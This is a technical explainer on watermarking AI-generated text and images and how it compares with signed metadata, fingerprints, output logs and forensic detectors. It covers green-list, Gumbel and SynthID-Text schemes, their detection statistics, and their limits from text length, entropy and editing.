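# Watermarking AI-generated outputs: what it shows about their origin, and its place beside classifiers and logs

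## What provenance means and the five ways to trace an AI output

An AI watermark is an imperceptible pattern that an AI system puts into the text, pictures, sound or video it produces. Someone with a matching detector can find the pattern and conclude that the content probably came from that system. Researchers and AI companies have worked on watermarks because machine-made content now often passes for human work, and someone who sees it in a news feed or a student's essay may have little other evidence of its origin.

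The missing information is generally called provenance, meaning where a piece of content came from and what happened to it afterwards. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which maintains an open technical standard for provenance, defines it as "the facts about the history of a piece of digital content".

### Four questions that people run together

Someone who asks whether a picture is "real" may want to know whether AI had a part in making it, which AI system was used, who used it, or whether the picture shows something that happened. Answering one of these questions doesn't necessarily answer the others. For example, a press photographer may use an AI tool to clean up a truthful picture, and an old, untouched photograph with a false caption can mislead people without any AI being involved.

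Christian Paquin (2025) argues that "AI or not" is no longer the most important question, because so much ordinary editing software now includes AI by default. Paquin would rather know where a file comes from, how and by whom it was generated, and how it has changed since. C2PA concedes that provenance information alone cannot establish whether content is accurate. A reader still has to decide how far to trust whoever vouches for it. Identifying the system that produced an output also doesn't identify the user. For example, the watermark that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, puts in Claude's text contains nothing about the person or organisation that asked for the text.

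### The five methods

- A *watermark* sits in the content itself, for instance in the choice of words or the exact values of pixels. The provider (the organisation that offers the AI system) fixes the pattern with a secret number, the key, and a detector normally needs that key to find it.
- *Signed metadata* is a record attached to a file. It lists facts such as the tool that made the file, and a cryptographic signature ties the record to its signer and to the exact content, so that tampering with either becomes evident. The usual format is C2PA's, known as Content Credentials.
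- A *fingerprint* leaves the content as it is. The provider computes a compact description of the finished picture or recording, stores it, and can later check whether an unknown file yields a similar description.
- An *output log* is the provider's stored record of what its system produced. The provider can search it for a disputed item and, if it also keeps an account record of who used the system, when and how, can trace the item to an account.
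- A *forensic detector* needs no preparation or help from the provider. It is a model that guesses, from style or from small flaws, whether unmarked content came from an AI system.

### One picture

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for a lifelike picture of a flooded high street and posts a screenshot of it as news. OpenAI attaches signed metadata to the original file, and since May 2026 it has also used Google DeepMind's SynthID to put a watermark in the pixels. The screenshot is a new file without the metadata, but the watermark may well have survived. OpenAI says in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that it uses both because metadata can hold more detail and a watermark lasts better through changes such as screenshots. A doubtful reader can upload the picture to OpenAI's public checking tool, which looks for both signals. If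 the tool finds neither, it gives no verdict, since the picture may have lost them.

A fingerprint could also help recover the lost record, since C2PA's standard allows for a lookup service that matches the screenshot against stored fingerprints. If OpenAI still has the picture in an output log, it could search the log and find the account that requested the picture, which nobody outside the company can do.

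The remaining method is the forensic detector. OpenAI built one for an earlier image model, DALL·E 3, and published its internal test results in *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). The detector recognised about 98% of DALL·E 3 pictures and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of pictures made without AI (its false positive rate on such pictures). But it also flagged roughly 5–10% of pictures from other AI models, so a flag was better evidence that AI had been involved than that the picture came from OpenAI.

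Whether the street ever flooded is something a reader would have to find out by other means.

### How a language model picks a word

A text watermark depends on how a language model writes. The model produces one token at a time, which may be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson put the number of tokens available to OpenAI's GPT models in 2022 at about 100,000. At each step, the model assigns every token a probability based on the text so far. The provider's software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely token.

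Entropy is the measure of how much real choice the model has at a step. If the candidate tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + …).

In one example from Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), "The weather today was cold and…", the next word could as easily be "overcast" as "grey". If the model gave each word a probability of one half (an illustrative figure), the entropy would be one bit, the same as a coin toss. In another example, "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…", only "Mathematica" fits. If the model gave that word a probability of 99% and a single alternative 1%, the entropy would be about 0.08 bits.

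A text watermark of the kind Anthropic uses replaces the random choice of the next word with one determined by a key and the few words before it. The choice still looks random to anyone without the key. Where the model has only one candidate for the next word, there is no random choice to replace, so that word can't carry the watermark. Aaronson proved an upper bound on how many tokens a detector needs to reach a given confidence, and the bound depends on the average entropy per token.

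### One paragraph of text

Suppose a student asks Claude for a paragraph on the causes of the French Revolution and pastes it into an essay. Such a paragraph can be worded in many ways, which leaves enough choice of words to embed a watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains that the watermark stays in the text when it is copied and pasted.

Signed metadata works poorly for text. A PDF or word-processor file can hold it, but a chat reply is a string of characters with no obvious place for a record, and copying and pasting the text loses any record attached to it. Some have tried hiding a credential in the text itself as invisible characters, but Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, an expert study for the European Commission, notes that anyone who knows a little programming can remove them.

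Fingerprints of text hardly exist. Puccetti explains that a passage has few distinctive features to extract, and that text takes up so little storage that a provider can keep all of it in an output log instead. To check the essay, the provider would search the log for passages whose similarity to the student's paragraph exceeds a threshold, set high enough that few human-written texts pass. Aaronson noted in 2022 that answering such queries could reveal how other people have been using the system. He also noted that a match means little when the system would give anybody the same text, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers.

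The student's teacher, who has neither the key nor the log, can still try a commercial forensic detector such as Pangram or GPTZero. Some detectors learn from large collections of human and machine text. Others use a language model to measure how probable the passage is, since machine text tends to consist of likelier words. Anthropic mentions a few habits that can reveal a model's writing, including frequent use of the word "quietly", but a student who also likes the word may be wrongly flagged. Puccetti finds that these detectors look effective on curated test sets but do worse in real use, and that paraphrasing makes them less effective.

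### Three meanings of "model watermarking"

The phrase "model watermarking" covers three practices, and confusion between them is common enough to be worth clearing up.

A provider can mark an output while the model is generating it, as in the weather example. It can also mark a finished output, by slightly changing the pixels of a picture or swapping synonyms in a text. Synonym-swapping predates large language models, and Puccetti reports that methods with access to the token probabilities consistently outperform it.

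The remaining practice is marking a model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves, so that a developer can prove that somebody else's model is a copy of its own. In Instructional Fingerprinting, one such technique that Puccetti describes, the owner keeps a secret key that makes a copy produce a particular text, even if the copy has been trained further. (These marks are also called "fingerprints", but they are unrelated to the stored descriptions of pictures above.) Proving ownership is an intellectual property matter and falls outside the subject of this report, which is the marking of outputs.

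The distinction is not perfectly clean, because changing a model's weights can also leave a detectable pattern in everything it writes. GaussMark, another technique in Puccetti's survey, adds a little random noise to some of the weights so that someone with the key can recognise the model's text. This counts as output marking and is mainly useful for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users of these models control the code that draws the tokens, so they can delete an ordinary watermark from it.

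### The safety system around a released model

When a company releases a model to the public, it adds safeguards that together make up a deployed safety system. If a user requests a fake photograph of a politician accepting a bribe, the model may refuse because its developer trained it to. If it does not, a safety classifier, a separate model that judges whether a request or an output is harmful, may block the picture. A picture that gets through carries a watermark and signed metadata. The provider keeps a copy in its output log and a note of the user in its account record, which together form the audit log. If someone complains, staff can consult this log and close the account.

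Marking, then, matters only once the system has produced the content. Aaronson nevertheless thought it could help a lot with safety. Most harmful uses of a text model he could think of, such as plagiarism, mass propaganda or imitating someone's style to incriminate them, depend on hiding the model's involvement, so a mark that reveals it would hamper nearly all of them. This argument is good for deceptive uses, but much weaker for someone who wants instructions for making a poison and doesn't plan to show them to anyone. In that case, the provider has to rely on refusing and blocking, and on its own records.

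### From a lecture in 2022 to deployment in 2026

Aaronson gave the lecture in November 2022, while on leave from the University of Texas at Austin to work at OpenAI. Hendrik Kirchner, an OpenAI engineer, had already built a working prototype of the watermark, and a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal. The hope was to include it in future GPT releases. Aaronson acknowledged that paraphrasing the text with another AI would remove the watermark.

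In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made a set of promises to the United States government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). One promise, as worded in WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), was to help users recognise AI-generated content through "robust provenance, watermarking, or both". This promise covered sound and pictures but not text.

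OpenAI had a text watermark but did not release it. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had debated the tool for about two years and that it had been ready for about one. Daily Nous' *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years* (2024) quotes the newspaper's account of employees torn between a commitment to transparency and the wish to keep users. According to BGR, the Journal also cited a detection rate of 99.9% and a survey in which about a third of ChatGPT users said they would stop using a watermarked version.

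OpenAI confirmed that the method existed and gave other reasons for holding it back. The watermark survived light paraphrasing, but a user could defeat it by translating the text, rewording it with a different model, or asking ChatGPT to put a special character between all the words and then deleting it. The company also worried that watermarking might stigmatise people who write in English as a second language and use AI for help, and that even a low false positive rate would produce many false alarms across a very large volume of text. The 99.9% figure is compatible with these problems if it describes long, unaltered passages, as seems most likely.

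Google published a text-marking method for models such as Gemini in October 2024, and Anthropic's present watermark is a version of it. But when Puccetti finished the Commission study in January 2026, none of the major providers offered the public an easy way to check whether a text came from its models. In August 2026, the European Union's AI Act began requiring providers to mark what their systems generate, and Anthropic announced its text watermark the same month. OpenAI followed on October 5, first offering watermarking as an option for software developers, with ChatGPT text in the EU due within weeks, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), which announced the change, still called text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

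## How a text watermark is written and read

To watermark text, a provider needs a rule for choosing tokens and a test that can find traces of the rule in the finished text. The best-known schemes start in the same way. Before each new token, the software feeds a key and the last few tokens into a hash function, which produces a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. The software uses that number to give every token in the vocabulary a score, then favours tokens with high scores. Anyone with the key can recompute the scores and check whether the text contains more high-scoring tokens than chance would explain. The check takes little compute because it needs neither the language model nor the original prompt.

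The schemes differ in what the scores look like and in how the scores influence the choice. These details determine how much the watermark disturbs the model's writing and how much text a detector needs.

### Green lists

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, use the simplest possible scores, with every token either green or red. At each step, the software does the following:

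1. It hashes the key and the previous token (or several previous tokens) and uses the result to seed a random number generator.
2. It splits the vocabulary at random into a green list, which holds a fraction γ of all tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
3. It takes the model's logits, the raw numbers that the model computes for each token before they become probabilities, and adds a fixed bonus δ to the logit of every green token.
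4. It converts the logits into probabilities and draws the next token as usual.

If the green tokens had a total probability of P_G before the bonus and the red tokens P_R, a green token with probability p ends up with

p·e^δ / (P_R + e^δ·P_G).

With δ = 2, the bonus multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by about 7.4. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" each have a probability of one half, and "overcast" is green and "grey" is red. The bonus then raises the probability of "overcast" to 88%. After a different preceding word the colours may be reversed, so the bonus doesn't make "overcast" more likely in general.

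The bonus has much less effect when one token is nearly certain. If "Mathematica" has a probability of 99% and is red, and the only alternative is green, "Mathematica" falls to about 93%. This distortion is small, but a larger δ would increase it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe a stricter version that bans red tokens. It is easier to detect, but it would sometimes stop a model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

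The detector recomputes the lists and counts the green tokens. In a text of T tokens by someone who doesn't know the lists, about γT should be green. If the actual number is G, the detector computes

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ)),

which is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds the expected count.

If γ = 0.5, an unmarked text of 91 tokens has an expected 45.5 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 4.77. A text of that length with 51 green tokens therefore has z = 5.5/4.77 = 1.15. Roughly one unmarked text in eight would score at least this high, so the score is very weak evidence of a watermark. For a text of 100 tokens, the expected number is 50 and the standard deviation is 5, so 72 green tokens give z = 22/5 = 4.4. Only about five unmarked texts in a million would score at least this high.

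Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z exceeds 4, which gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. How likely a flagged essay is to be watermarked also depends on how many essays carry a watermark. The false positive rate is accurate only if the colours of the tokens are independent of each other, and repetition makes them dependent. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that uses the name thirty times gets thirty green tokens from one coincidence. Detectors can correct for this by counting each repeated sequence only once.

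In one experiment, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had OPT-1.3B, a small open model, generate about 500 passages of 200 tokens, each continuing the opening of a news-like text, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. On average, 159.5 of the 200 tokens were green, and 98.4% of the passages passed the threshold. Most of the passages below it had low entropy, typically because the model was reproducing memorised human-written text. When the researchers excluded the quarter of passages with the lowest entropy, the detector identified all the others.

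### Aaronson's scheme

Green lists change the model's probabilities, but Aaronson's slightly earlier scheme leaves them unchanged on average. Aaronson's *Theory and AI Alignment* calls it the "Gumbel Softmax Scheme", and other researchers often call it the Gumbel watermark.

Here the score of each candidate token i is a number rᵢ between 0 and 1. If the model gives the token a probability of pᵢ, the software picks the token with the highest value of

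rᵢ^(1/pᵢ).

Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.75 and a score of 0.6, while "grey" has a probability of 0.25 and a score of 0.8. Raising each score to the power of 1/probability gives 0.6^(1/0.75) ≈ 0.51 for "overcast" and 0.8^4 ≈ 0.41 for "grey". "Overcast" has the higher result, so it is chosen despite its lower score. An unlikely token can also be chosen, but only if its score is very close to 1.

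To see why the probabilities don't change, treat the scores as independent random numbers, evenly spread between 0 and 1. The chance that rᵢ^(1/pᵢ) is below some value x is the chance that rᵢ is below x^pᵢ, which is simply x^pᵢ. The chance that all the other tokens stay below x is the product of their own such terms. Since all the probabilities add up to 1, that product is x^(1−pᵢ). The chance that token i wins is therefore

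∫₀¹ x^(1−pᵢ) · pᵢx^(pᵢ−1) dx = ∫₀¹ pᵢ dx = pᵢ.

So a token with a probability of 25% is chosen 25% of the time, just as in an ordinary draw. *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (Lattimore, 2026) equivalently defines the rule as picking the token with the largest pᵢ/(−log rᵢ).

The detector looks up the score r of each token that actually appears in the text and adds up

S = Σ ln(1/(1−r)).

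In unmarked text, each token contributes 1 on average, and the total has a standard deviation of √T. In marked text, the chosen tokens tend to have high scores, so the total is larger. When the model has an even choice between two words, the chosen word contributes 1.5 on average. A hundred such choices would give a total of about 150, whereas unmarked text would give about 100, with a standard deviation of 10. When only one token is possible, the model picks it whatever its score, so it contributes 1 on average, as in unmarked text.

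Aaronson's scheme trades variety for accuracy, because the key, the context and the probabilities together determine the next token. A user who sends the same prompt ten times would get the same answer each time, unless the provider changes the key or adds some randomness.

### SynthID-Text

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, the Google DeepMind method on which Anthropic based Claude's watermark. The software draws several candidates for the next token from the model's probabilities, then runs a knockout tournament between them. Every token has a separate score, 0 or 1, for each round. These scores depend on the key and the preceding tokens (four in the paper's experiments).

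A tournament with two rounds needs four candidates. Suppose that, after "The weather today was cold and…", the software draws "grey", "overcast", "overcast" and "damp". The same word may come up more than once, and likelier words usually do. Suppose the key and the context give these scores:

| Word | Score in round 1 | Score in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| grey | 1 | 0 |
| overcast | 0 | 1 |
| damp | 1 | 1 |

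The software pairs the candidates at random. In round 1, "grey" beats the first "overcast" and "damp" beats the second. In round 2, "damp" beats "grey" by 1 to 0 and becomes the next word. If two paired candidates had tied, the software would have picked one of them at random.

The detector then averages the scores of all the tokens in the text over all the rounds:

Score = (1/mT) Σₜ Σₗ gₗ(xₜ),

where m is the number of rounds and gₗ(xₜ) is the score of token xₜ in round l. Unmarked text averages about one half. The word "damp" in the example scored 1 in both rounds, and many such words push the average up.

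A single round between two candidates also preserves the model's probabilities on average. For example, the model might give "overcast" a probability of 90% and "grey" 10%. If both words have the same score, the random tie-break leaves "overcast" at 90%. If only "overcast" scores 1, "grey" wins only when both draws are "grey", which happens 1% of the time, so "overcast" wins 99% of the time. If only "grey" scores 1, "overcast" wins only when both draws are "overcast", which happens 81% of the time. The last two cases are equally common, and 99% and 81% average to 90%.

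With three candidates per match, the corresponding figures are 99.9% and 72.9%. Counting ties, "overcast" wins about 88% of the time, so the watermark has distorted the model's choice. Google DeepMind offers this kind of configuration for cases where a strong signal matters more than quality.

Adding rounds also strengthens the watermark, but with diminishing returns, because each round leaves less choice for the next. Most of the paper's experiments used 30 rounds. Actually drawing the candidates for 30 rounds would require more than a billion per token, so the software can instead calculate how each round shifts the probabilities. On Gemma 7B-IT, a small Google model, this calculation added 0.57% to the time per token.

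Dathathri and colleagues also compared SynthID-Text with Aaronson's scheme on open models. At the same false positive rate and text length, SynthID-Text detected more of the marked texts. Its lead was larger when entropy was low, for example at a low temperature.

### The test on Gemini users

Google then tested the non-distorting version on users of Gemini, its chatbot. It sent a random share of their queries to a watermarked model and an equivalent number to an unwatermarked one, and compared the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Across about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller controlled study, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side and had no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness,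 helpfulness or overall quality.

This is strong evidence that the watermark doesn't make ordinary chat answers noticeably worse, but weaker evidence about specialised work. The two rates cover only responses that users chose to rate, and a small loss in, say, legal drafting could disappear in the average. Ratings of single answers also can't show whether answers to the same question have become more alike, and Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that their method does reduce this variety.

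Results for one scheme may not carry over to others. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) cites earlier studies in which watermarking lowered performance on practical tasks or made models follow instructions less well. Anthropic reports finding no effect on content, creativity or readability in internal tests of watermarking for Claude, but its announcement gives no figures.

### What "distortion-free" covers

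Researchers have used "distortion-free" for several different guarantees, which Dathathri and colleagues rank by strength. The weakest, worked through above, is that each single token keeps its original probability when averaged over all possible scores.

Even with this guarantee, the watermark can distort the text as a whole. If the same four tokens recur in a response, they produce the same hash and the same scores, so the watermark pushes the next choice in the same direction as before. In bad cases the model gets stuck in a loop. SynthID-Text avoids this with repeated context masking. The software records which contexts it has used and draws the next token normally when one recurs. Every complete response then has its original probability, again averaged over keys.

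Even so, two responses to the same prompt may resemble each other more than they should, because the software clears its record of used contexts when a response ends. Keeping the record across many responses would extend the guarantee to all of them together, but it would require more computation and weaken the signal, since more tokens would go unmarked. Google kept the record for only one response at a time in most of its experiments.

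*A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) traces these compromises to a single optimisation problem, from which it derives green lists, Aaronson's scheme and SynthID-Text. The designer makes the expected score as high as possible without exceeding a limit on distortion. Green lists and the individual rounds of SynthID-Text limit how far the probabilities may move at each step, whatever the scores are. Aaronson's scheme limits only how far the average of the probabilities over all scores may move, so at any one step the scores can override the probabilities completely.

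In experiments by Gloaguen and colleagues, methods that limited only the average distortion gave a strong signal and good quality but very little variety, while methods that limited distortion at each step kept more variety but tended to lose some quality. A watermark can therefore be distortion-free in a precise sense and still noticeably reduce variety, for instance when a customer asks for fifty different slogans. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025) proposes a scheme that allows far more varied outputs than one earlier distortion-free method, so better designs may well reduce this loss.

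### What "undetectable" covers

All of these averages are over many possible keys, but a real user typically sees text generated with the same key, or the same few, again and again. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, set a standard that accounts for this. By their definition, a watermark is undetectable if nobody without the key can feasibly tell the marked model from the original, even by sending as many prompts as they can and choosing each one based on earlier answers. This also means they can't notice any loss of quality or variety.

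Aaronson's guarantee falls short of this standard. As Christ and colleagues understand it, the guarantee holds only if no two outputs share a stretch of text of a certain length, and a user can easily cause such repetition. SynthID-Text with a fixed key also falls short. Desyatirikov describes a test that recognised it on open models without the key. The tester has the model repeat a sentence with a fixed ending and then pick a random word from a short list. Since the same ending always produces the same scores, the model keeps picking the same words more often than it should.

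Christ and colleagues avoid the problem by marking only the later part of each response. Their software begins with ordinary random draws and tracks how much randomness the text contains. When there is enough, it uses the text so far as the seed for marking the rest. Two responses will almost never begin with the same long random passage, so the scores don't repeat in a way that anyone could exploit. The proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse).

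Their scheme comes with two further guarantees:

- *Soundness*: a text that someone wrote independently of the key has a negligible chance of triggering the detector.
- *Completeness*: the detector will almost certainly recognise a marked text if enough randomness went into writing it.

Christ and colleagues measure the randomness of a specific text by its empirical entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability that the model would produce exactly that text. A response with a probability of one in a million has an empirical entropy of about 20 bits.

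None of this protects the mark against editing. The original construction needs a large block of text to stay completely unchanged. The provider can still find an "undetectable" mark by using the key.

### How length limits the signal

Suppose that 60% of the tokens in a marked text are green, with γ = 0.5. The formula for z then becomes

z = (0.6T − 0.5T) / (0.5√T) = 0.2√T.

The average z is 2 for a text of 100 tokens, 2.8 for 200 tokens and 4 for 400. Doubling z takes four times as much text, because the surplus of green tokens grows in proportion to T while the random variation grows with √T. About half of all such 400-token texts would fall short of a threshold of 4.

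Short texts are therefore a problem for any watermark of this kind, however good the detector is. A two-sentence product review may contain too few word choices to distinguish a marked text from an unmarked one that matches the watermark by chance. A provider could lower the threshold to catch more short marked texts, but at a threshold of 2 the detector would wrongly flag about 2% of unmarked text.

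### How entropy limits the signal

The share of green tokens in a watermarked text depends on how much freedom the model had in choosing them. Suppose γ = 0.5, δ = 2, and every token would be an even choice between two words without the watermark. Both words are green a quarter of the time and both are red a quarter of the time. In the remaining cases, the model picks the green word with a probability of 88%. About 69% of the tokens are therefore green, and an average text reaches a z of 4 after roughly 110 tokens.

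If every choice is instead 99% to 1%, only about 51.7% of the tokens come out green, and an average text needs nearly 14,000 tokens to reach the same z. Aaronson's score needs fewer tokens for the same number of standard deviations, about 64 in the first case and 7,000 in this one, but the ratio between the two cases is nearly as large. Real prose mixes both kinds of choice, so these figures give a range and aren't predictions for any actual model.

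A better detector can narrow the gap somewhat. Lattimore keeps Aaronson's way of choosing tokens but replaces the logarithm in the detection score with a function that gives more weight to scores very close to 1. An unlikely word is chosen only if it has such a score, so these scores are strong evidence of a watermark. If the unlikely word in the last example became ten times rarer, the text would need to be about 45 times longer with Aaronson's detection score but, according to Lattimore's analysis, only about ten times longer with the new one. Lattimore also proves that no detector of this general type could do much better.

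Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to have lower entropy, meaning they are more certain of the next token, and that training on human feedback can reduce entropy further. If so, text watermarks may get harder to detect as models improve, unless detection improves too. Low temperatures also reduce entropy. Anthropic warns that six of its older models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, may not reliably mark their text if a developer changes the temperature or the settings that exclude unlikely tokens.

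### Code, facts and proofreading

Some text has low entropy whichever model writes it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of a line of code that adds up the numbers in an array. After the first few characters the rest is almost forced, and a human programmer would write much the same line. For this reason, Anthropic expects code to carry less of a watermark than most other text. The remaining choices are mainly in comments and other places where the wording is arbitrary, such as variable names.

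Factual text has similar gaps wherever it gives a date, a quotation or a chemical formula. A long factual article can still carry enough of a signal overall because, unlike a bare list of dates, it also contains many sentences that could have been worded differently.

A watermark is even harder to detect in text that a model has only proofread. Suppose a model changes 20 tokens in a person's 1,000-token essay. Even if all 20 replacements are green, only about half of the other 980 tokens will be, for a total of about 510 and a z of about 0.6. An unmarked essay would score that high more than a quarter of the time. According to Anthropic, a translation by Claude is different because Claude chooses every word.

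Mathematicians are interested in how little entropy a watermark can work with and still survive some changes to the text. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) points out that earlier undetectable schemes with this kind of robustness generally needed many tokens whose entropy grew with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that logarithm is about 17 bits, the entropy of picking uniformly among all of them, and a model writing sensible sentences never chooses that freely.

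Mazor and colleagues construct an undetectable scheme that needs only one bit from a constant fraction of the tokens in a long enough passage. It tolerates random replacement of up to nearly half of the tokens, under a stronger cryptographic assumption than Christ and colleagues make. This is a theoretical result, and the passage may have to be very long. The scheme also doesn't help with the line of code, which may have only a dozen tokens, most of them with far less than one bit.

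### What is known about Claude's mark

Anthropic says its version of SynthID-Text doesn't make Claude choose a word it wouldn't otherwise have considered, such as "nubilous" for "overcast". This is consistent with a tournament, because all the candidates come from the model's own probabilities. Anthropic's explanation doesn't make clear whether Claude's software has a special rule for cases where only one word is right, such as "Mathematica", or leaves them to the tournament. If every candidate is "Mathematica", the tournament will select it without a special rule.

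Desyatirikov lists what else the company has not disclosed:

- how many preceding tokens or words go into the hash
- how many keys there are, and whether they change over time
- what the software does when a context repeats
- when it skips marking altogether

Anthropic's public explanations also give no detection threshold or false positive rate, so outsiders can't calculate how long a passage from Claude must be for a detection result to be informative.

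The handling of repeated contexts affects whether a user's own words are watermarked when a model repeats them. In the standard open-source version of SynthID-Text, only contexts in the model's response count as already used. Desyatirikov changed a copy of this software so that contexts in the prompt count too. When a model running the changed version repeated a sentence from the prompt, the software treated the contexts as already used and left the copied text unmarked. This would be a sensible way to avoid labelling a person's writing as Claude's when Claude repeats it, but whether Anthropic does this is unknown.

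Desyatirikov also looked for signs of the watermark in Claude's answers, without access to the key or to Anthropic's detector. In the final version of the test, Claude wrote out a forty-digit number and then chose one of four fruits. Nine versions of the number differed only in the last digit. That digit should have little influence on the choice of fruit unless there is a watermark, in which case changing the digit changes the hash and may change which fruit Claude favours.

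In September 2026, the share of answers with the most popular fruit varied by 57 percentage points across the nine numbers for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic said was watermarked. It varied by 7 and 12 points for two older, still unmarked models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused more often for some numbers than for others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. An unmarked open model also varied by 59 points on a similar test, so a large variation alone is weak evidence of a watermark.

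Better evidence came in November, after Anthropic had listed the older models as marked. On the same prompts as before, Sonnet 5's preference now varied by 47 points, and it refused nothing. The digits that raised or lowered its preference were largely the same as for Fable (a correlation of 0.86), and two newer marked models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, followed a similar pattern. Desyatirikov thinks the most plausible explanation is that these models carry a watermark that depends on the preceding text and share the same keys, though only Anthropic's detector could confirm that any given answer is marked. Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic also lists as marked, still showed almost no variation, and Desyatirikov cannot explain why.

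## How images, audio and video are watermarked

Pictures and sound offer far more room for a watermark than text, where it can use only the few choices that a language model leaves open. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, because each pixel has separate values from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. If every number changed by 1, hardly anyone would notice. Fritz (2026) notes in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content*, another expert study for the European Commission, that text watermarks can hold only a few bits of data, while pictures, sound and video can hold longer messages.

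A very simple watermark shows how much these numbers help. Suppose a key assigns +1 or −1 at random to each of the N values, and the software adds these to the picture. The detector subtracts the picture's average value, multiplies each remaining value by its +1 or −1, and adds up the results. The watermark contributes 1 for every value, or N in total. The picture's own contributions mostly cancel out, leaving a random total with a standard deviation of σ√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the picture's values. The signal is therefore

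z = N / (σ√N) = √N / σ.

With σ = 50, a plausible figure for a photograph, z is about 18. A text watermark may need over a hundred tokens to reach a z of 4.

But trimming one column of pixels from the left edge destroys this watermark, because each remaining pixel then lines up with the sign meant for its neighbour. Modern methods therefore use neural networks to find patterns that survive such changes.

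Some pictures also have little room for a watermark. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's technical paper on its image watermark, lists logos, pixel art, sparse drawings and black-and-white photographs among the pictures that are hard to watermark, and suggests leaving nearly uniform pictures unmarked. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report, says robust techniques are still lacking for pictures whose pixels are all pure black or pure white.

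### Marking a finished picture

One design, often called post-hoc watermarking, adds the mark after the AI system has finished the picture. It uses two neural networks. The encoder makes faint changes to the picture, and the decoder serves as the detector. The developer trains them together:

1. The encoder marks a picture.
2. The software alters the result at random, for example by compressing, cropping, resizing or blurring it.
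3. The decoder tries to find the mark. It also sees unmarked pictures, which it should reject.
4. The software adjusts both networks to reduce the decoder's errors while keeping the mark faint.

After many rounds, the encoder has learned to produce patterns that survive these alterations, and the decoder has learned to recognise them. Gowal and colleagues write the goal as

minimise E[ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1)], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε.

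Here x is a picture, f the encoder, g the decoder, τ a random alteration and ℓ a penalty for a wrong answer. The first term penalises missed marks and the second false alarms. The condition limits the visible difference d between the original and the marked picture to ε. A higher ε allows a mark that survives alteration better but is more visible.

A watermark can be stronger in some parts of an image than in others. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermark Anything with Localized Messages*, first train their networks without regard to how visible the mark is. They then continue training with a map of how much each pixel can change before people notice, which makes the mark stronger in textured areas and fainter in flat ones such as a clear sky. They acknowledge that a regular pattern can still be visible in some pictures, for instance in animal fur.

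*WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 image watermarks against 34 kinds of alteration and attack. Many modern ones tolerated moderate compression, blur and small crops, but many otherwise robust ones failed when the picture was rotated by anything other than a right angle. As with the trimmed column, the change moved the pattern away from where the detector checked for it. Some methods add a second signal that lets the detector estimate the rotation and undo it, though this somewhat reduces picture quality.

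### Marking a picture during generation

The other design builds the mark into the generation process. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random numbers, called noise, and turn them into a picture over many steps. They often do this in a compressed form, and a final network, the image decoder, converts the result into pixels. (It has nothing to do with the decoder that reads a watermark.)

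In a method called Stable Signature, the developer trains the image decoder further until every picture it produces contains the same hidden string of bits.

Other methods mark the noise that a diffusion model starts from. Tree-Ring puts a pattern of rings into the noise's frequencies. *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models* (2025) explains that the detection software runs the diffusion process backwards from the picture to estimate the original noise, then looks for the pattern. Fritz reports that the rings distort the noise enough to lower the quality and variety of the images.

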